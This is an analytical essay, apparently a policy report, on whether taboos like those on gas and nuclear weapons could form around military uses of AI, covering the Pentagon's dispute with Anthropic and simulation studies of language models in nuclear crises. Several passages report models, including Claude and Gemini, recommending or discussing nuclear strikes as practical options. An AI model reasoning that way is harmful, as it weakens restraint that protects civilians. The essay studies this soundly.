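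The same model often gave different answers to the same question, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, so part of this variation was predictable. But officials who asked a model once would have no way of knowing that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Wording can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

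The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how readily models turn to nuclear weapons. Payne's models faced an opponent that could escalate over many turns, while Jensen's answered one question at a time. Together, the studies suggest that a model may rarely recommend a nuclear strike at the start of a crisis but still recommend one after a series of threats and replies. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are less useful than the finding that the rates vary so much.

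Human advisers have sometimes upheld the taboo by urging leaders not to consider nuclear options, as Colin Powell did before the Gulf War of 1991. A model that lists every option would bring nuclear threats back into consideration, even if it ranked them last. The pledge on human control does not prevent this. Governments could reduce the risk by running each question many times, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for tests, or by keeping language models out of nuclear planning.

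### The Pentagon's AI strategy and Anthropic's terms

US policy has never required a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but does not ban such weapons.

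In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy. According to Hiebert, it called for removing bureaucratic barriers to AI and using AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The same month Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under that wording, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so the stalemate in Geneva also affects what the Pentagon can demand from its suppliers.

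Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and that proper safeguards did not exist. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. Its limit on weapons was therefore closer to a safety standard than to a taboo, and better models could remove the reason for it.

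On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Amodei refused on 26 February. The Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. Hegseth announced the supply chain label on 27 February, and President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, American forces relied on Claude in the attack on Iran. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it could switch providers.

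The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was mainly about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of military operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, objected that Anthropic wanted a "private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

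This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But Anthropic had set its limits openly in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. The Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a security risk, which also kept other contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that this doubt arose when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

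### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged both. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

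On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motives did not matter. The court reasoned that Anthropic could limit what the military's software would do, since the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

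Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The ruling matters most for restraint because a company that wants to limit military uses of its AI now risks losing other customers as well as the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

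The ruling is not final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by late November.

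### What a supplier can control

Even if Anthropic wins, its terms would still allow most military uses of AI. They allowed Claude to suggest and rank targets in Iran as long as a person made the final decision. Asked about the strike on the school in Minab, Amodei said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models but thought the military had followed this rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that the company cannot know whether the military followed the rule without knowing what Claude did. The objection is fair, because a contractual limit does little if the supplier cannot see when the customer breaks it, and a military is unlikely to let a company watch its operations.

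A supplier is also easy to replace if its competitors will accept the work. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, much as Palantir had taken over from Google on Project Maven. OpenAI's national security chief argued that the deal contained a safeguard, because the military can reach the company's models only through the cloud and so cannot build them into weapons. Cloud-only access would keep the models out of a drone that has lost its radio link, but they could still draw up a list of targets at headquarters.

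Companies would have more influence if they all refused the same uses. Some of their staff supported this. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned within days of the Pentagon deal. But every leading supplier would have to hold to a common position, and Elon Musk's company xAI had also begun providing its Grok model to the US military.

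## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The main enemies of the Second World War bombed each other's cities but did not use gas against each other, and no country has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. No single condition explains in every case why some limits last and others collapse, but a clear boundary comes closest. On that evidence, governments have a good chance of keeping AI out of the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. They have much less chance of stigmatising software that recommends targets, or cyberattacks run by AI. Autonomous weapons fall somewhere in between.

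The table compares six weapons and methods of fighting. Gas appears twice because its outcome differed between the two world wars. In the entry for the second, "first use" means the first use in that war. Many entries are matters of judgment.

| Condition | Gas, 1914–18 | Gas, 1939–45 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | City bombing | Atomic bomb | Blinding lasers | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
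| Rule before first use | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Clear boundary | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Visible and attributable use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Often not |
| Low military value | Unknown at first | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Credible retaliation in kind | Not at first | Yes | Limited | Yes | Only between nuclear powers | Untested | Yes |
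| Distinctive horror | Only once used | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes, after 1945 | Yes | No |
| Organised campaigners | Few | Yes | Mainly Britain | Mainly governments | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Later enforcement | None | Weak until 1993 | One trial | None | None | None | Late sanctions |
| Outcome | Massive use | Mostly withheld between main enemies | Limits collapsed | Limits collapsed | No use in war since 1945 | No confirmed use | Constant use, mostly with limited damage |

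Submarine attacks and bombing count as visible because the victims usually knew who had attacked them. But they often could not tell whether the attack had broken a rule.

### Which weapons governments agree to limit

Watts focuses mainly on the weapons themselves and identifies six properties that affect whether governments accept limits. The most important is effectiveness, which includes the ability to reach enemies who were previously safe. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, but armies have kept the right to use them on soldiers because little else works as well against people in fortified positions.

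A weapon that many armies already own is also harder to ban. Governments more readily ban weapons whose wounds their field hospitals cannot treat, such as those that leave fragments invisible to X-rays. Notoriety also makes a ban more likely, and a patient campaign can create it, as happened with landmines. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the established military order, usually escape control. The crossbow let a peasant kill a knight, and although the Church banned it in 1139, armies were using it widely by the end of the century. Watts finds no consistent relationship between a weapon's novelty and whether it is controlled.

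Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, revise this list and a similar one by Crootof, then apply the result to AI. They treat whether governments want a limit separately from whether they can make it work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, danger to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. To work, a limit needs a clear line, armed forces able to obey it, and a way to check whether others do. It also needs the agreement of every country that matters, which is easier to get when there are few of them.

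Watts considers disruptive weapons especially hard to restrict, while Scharre and Lamberth treat the danger of instability as a reason to limit them. They can cite the Cold War treaties on missile defences and medium-range missiles. Whether disruptiveness hinders or encourages limits may depend on whom a weapon threatens. The crossbow threatened knights and helped their enemies, but an unlimited race in missile defences threatened both superpowers.

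Watts finds that governments accept rules on using a common weapon more readily than a ban on it, but Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans hold up better in war. Both findings can be right, because rules on use may be easier to agree to than a ban but harder to keep. Governments signed the submarine rules of 1936 after refusing to abolish submarines, and the rules broke down within weeks of the outbreak of war.

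Neither account fits the atomic bomb well. Watts calls nuclear weapons "remarkably regulation resistant" because the nuclear powers have refused any specific law against using them. Yet those powers have not used them in war for more than eighty years. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, including treaties on nuclear tests, stockpiles and proliferation, but not this record of non-use. A theory of which weapons governments will regulate by treaty therefore does not fully explain which weapons become taboo.

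### Testing the conditions against each other

A rule made in advance did not prevent the gas attacks of 1915, and the atomic bomb became taboo without one. Such a rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, though it can help later governments treat a weapon as already forbidden.

Between the wars, military knowledge of gas changed at least as much as the law did. Scharre and Lamberth note that in 1915 armies were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know what gas could do. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. By 1939, commanders knew that gas would make the war more horrible but would not decide it.

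Gas and city bombing in the Second World War are the most useful cases to compare, because the same governments faced both at the same time. People dreaded both and each side could retaliate in kind, so horror and fear of retaliation were not enough to preserve a limit. The clearest remaining difference is that "no gas" was a much easier limit to recognise than "no bombs on civilians".

Scharre and Lamberth add that leaders could keep gas in storage under central control, whereas a limit on bombing depended on crews finding the right target at night. The comparison is imperfect because the Royal Air Force had wanted to bomb German industry, while neither army was keen on gas.

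Every limit in the table that lasted had a fairly clear boundary, while the limits on submarines and bombing, which did not last, lacked one. A clear boundary is not enough by itself, since the ban on crossbows was simple and still failed. Scharre and Lamberth also find successful treaties with complicated rules, mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those treaties involved only two countries and governed what they built or deployed in peacetime.

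Treaty drafters can also make a boundary look clearer than it is. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions bans them under all circumstances, but its definition leaves out some weapons that scatter smaller bombs. One exception covers weapons that contain fewer than ten of these bombs and meet four other technical conditions.

Watts agrees with Scharre and Lamberth that military value matters most in whether restraint lasts. The laser and submarine cases support this view, since governments gave up blinding lasers, which had little military use, and kept submarines, which were very useful. The atomic bomb is the main exception, since the United States did not use it in Korea or Vietnam despite its military value. A weapon's value also depends on circumstances. Japan's rulers took control of gun production in 1607 and let it dwindle, and the country managed with few guns for about 250 years because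 it had no serious enemies. It rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

Bombing became routine even though the attacks were visible and attributable. But nobody can punish a violation they can't see, or answer it in kind. Governments took months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, whereas soldiers at Ypres knew at once who had released the gas.

Campaigners helped to stigmatise gas, the atomic bomb and lasers, but soldiers have sometimes enforced a limit themselves. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing Germans they caught with one.

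Experts disagree about enforcement. Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution uses the history of expanding bullets to argue that a ban needs credible verification. Scharre and Lamberth reply, in effect, that neither the bullet ban nor the Geneva Protocol had inspectors, and that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it works. Their argument is more convincing for wars between equals, where the enemy will notice a violation and can respond, while Trabucco's is stronger for victims who cannot respond, such as the Ethiopians whom Italy gassed in 1935–36.

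On this evidence, a clear boundary looks close to necessary for restraint in war. Where each side's restraint depends on the other's, it also looks necessary that each can see when the other crosses that boundary. An earlier rule, low military value, fear of retaliation, campaigners and enforcement all help, but each has been absent in some case where limits survived. A taboo may form only around weapons that people find especially horrible, but milder kinds of restraint don't require this. The superpowers limited missile defences for decades, though no one found them especially horrible. Whether a weapon is new seems to make no consistent difference.

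### The limits of a few famous cases

These conclusions are tentative because the table has only seven columns, while eight conditions that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations. Changing one disputed entry, such as the military value of gas in 1939, could change the result.

The cases are also not independent. Opponents of the atomic bomb and of blinding lasers both compared those weapons to gas, so the two later successes may partly have been copied from the first.

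The historical record may favor tacit limits that succeeded. Three of Scharre and Lamberth's 44 entries involved no explicit agreement: the saw-toothed bayonet, anti-satellite weapons and the neutron bomb. They rate all three as successes. A tacit limit that failed would have left no treaty and few records, so historians could easily miss it.

The causes also overlap. Horrifying weapons attract campaigners, who press for simple rules. An army that expects never to use a weapon may not learn how useful it would have been. Watts accepts that politics, culture, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's properties.

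Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful by showing which policies will not transfer. This defence is reasonable, but it better supports using past cases to warn that a policy may fail than to predict that one will succeed.

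### Whether AI is too general for a taboo

Critics also object that AI is a general technology, like electricity, with thousands of harmless uses. They argue that no army will give it up and that nobody can say exactly what it includes. Trabucco writes that AI weapons are too diffuse for an outright ban but matter too much to ignore.

Scharre and Lamberth accept this for AI as a whole, comparing a promise of "no AI" to a late nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. But governments of that period tried to restrict particular products of industry, including gas shells and exploding bullets, and some of those limits lasted. The limits on submarines and aircraft failed because of how navies and air forces fought with them, not because governments had trouble defining a submarine.

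A prohibition can also apply to one use of a technology that people accept elsewhere. Police forces and private citizens use expanding bullets that armies have renounced. Governments may use tear gas on rioters but not on enemy soldiers. The use of chlorine to disinfect drinking water has not made chlorine attacks acceptable. The objection therefore rules out a taboo on AI as a whole but not a taboo on a particular military use of it.

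Software creates a problem that industrial weapons did not, because a bomb that uses AI can look the same as one without it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting weapons and behavior that outsiders can observe. For example, governments could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, or set rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels. A drone ban would be fairly easy to check, but Ukraine and Russia both depend on such drones.

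Another suggestion is to control the specialised chips that AI needs. That might work for the largest models, which run in data centres, but it would do little about weapons like the Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia, which use cheap onboard computers.

### Four military uses of AI compared

The same conditions give different results for the four main military uses of AI.

| Condition | Software that recommends targets | Weapons that choose targets | AI-run cyberattacks | AI in nuclear launch |
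|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule before first use | No | No | No | Yes, as a pledge |
| Clear boundary | No | Possible for attacks on people | No | Yes, for the final decision |
| Visible and attributable use | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Hard to check |
| Low military value | No | No | No | Yes |
| Credible retaliation in kind | Not in Gaza or Iran | Yes, in Ukraine | Yes | Yes |
| Distinctive horror | Little | Some | Little | Yes |
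| Organised campaigners | Few | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Later enforcement | None | None | Only for the attack itself | None |
| Likely outcome | Acceptance, perhaps with rules on checking | Uncertain | Acceptance, with limits on damage | Restraint |

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on public revulsion. For its survey in January 2026, 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from not at all appropriate to completely appropriate. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

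The autonomous defence system got the lowest rating in every country. People were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets for air strikes. But the autonomous system's average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89, so the unease about autonomous weapons is much weaker than a taboo.

The survey also suggests that fear of AI may not encourage restraint as fear of nuclear fallout did. People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues think some of these people may want their own country to have a technology that its rivals will use anyway. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. If AI becomes more useful in everyday life, campaigners may find it harder to make military AI seem alien or horrible.

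These results have limits. The survey came before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and it did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The autonomous weapon in the question was defensive and attacked enemy forces, so respondents might have judged an attack drone in a city more harshly. None of the questions covered cyberattacks or nuclear launch.

### Software that recommends targets

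Targeting software meets almost none of the conditions. A ban would have to distinguish software that organises information from software that proposes targets, and the American Maven system does both. Outsiders rarely learn what the software did in a particular strike. The armies that have used it most openly were fighting enemies who could not respond with similar software.

Limits on how armies use the software are more realistic than a ban, which fits Watts's view of weapons that armies already own. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) suggests a model for such limits. One of the CCW's protocols requires governments to help clear unexploded munitions after a war, without banning any weapon. The article proposes comparable duties for autonomous weapons, including records of which system an army used, where and with what settings. Such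 records would suit targeting software at least as well. If the Pentagon had released them, they could have shown whether Maven or Claude proposed the school in Minab as a target.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons have drawn much more organised opposition. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that many governments will back a statement of concern. There is public unease too. In the nine-country survey, people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the autonomous weapon, though hardly less willing to accept military AI in general.

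Military value is the main obstacle to restraint. A drone that needs no radio link can reach soldiers whom jamming would otherwise protect, and Watts thinks governments refuse to limit weapons that give them this kind of access. Central control would also be difficult. A government can lock gas in a depot, but drone units near the front need their weapons at hand and can change the software quickly.

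A total ban on autonomy would also cover air-defence systems that armies have used for decades. The Lieber Institute article therefore recommends a narrower ban on weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. It compares this proposal to the CCW's ban on undetectable fragments, which forbids one harmful property and leaves other fragmentation weapons legal.

The narrower line is the best one available, but it is less clear than "no gas". A drone programmed to attack vehicles will kill the people inside them. Encrypted software and the vagueness of "meaningful" would also make violations hard to prove. Governments might still observe such a rule where they have little to gain from breaking it, but in a war like the one in Ukraine they would have strong reasons to stretch it.

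### AI-run cyberattacks

Victims of a cyberattack suffer the same harm whether a person or an AI directed it, so an AI-run attack is not distinctively horrible. Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to be hardest when many countries would have to take part, and controlling these attacks would require criminals to comply as well.

Governments limit the damage they do more than the methods they use, so a ban on attacking hospitals or power grids, with or without AI, would be more likely to succeed than a ban on using AI. AI will make attacks on critical infrastructure cheaper and more frequent, which will test the existing voluntary norms against them.

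### AI in nuclear launch

The pledge to keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons with people meets more of the conditions than any other limit on military AI. It came before any known use, draws a clear boundary and requires leaders to give up little, and only the nine nuclear-armed countries have to keep it. The existing taboo on using nuclear weapons also helps, because people who dread nuclear war already agree that a machine should not start one.

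Countries without nuclear weapons are also pressing for the pledge. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, probably more because of its aim of abolition than because of human control, which most of them have already endorsed.

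Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably could not see whether a government was limiting AI in its nuclear command. That would seriously weaken most agreements, but it matters less here because the danger of an accidental launch gives a government good reason to keep its promise even if its rivals break theirs.

AI advisers could still weaken the nuclear taboo. The taboo forbids any nuclear use, but the models in Payne's simulated crises tended to treat only all-out destruction as off limits. Claude and Gemini in particular discussed nuclear weapons as practical options, with little sign of moral reluctance.

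The pledge would be hardest to keep if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond, because automatic retaliation would then look useful.
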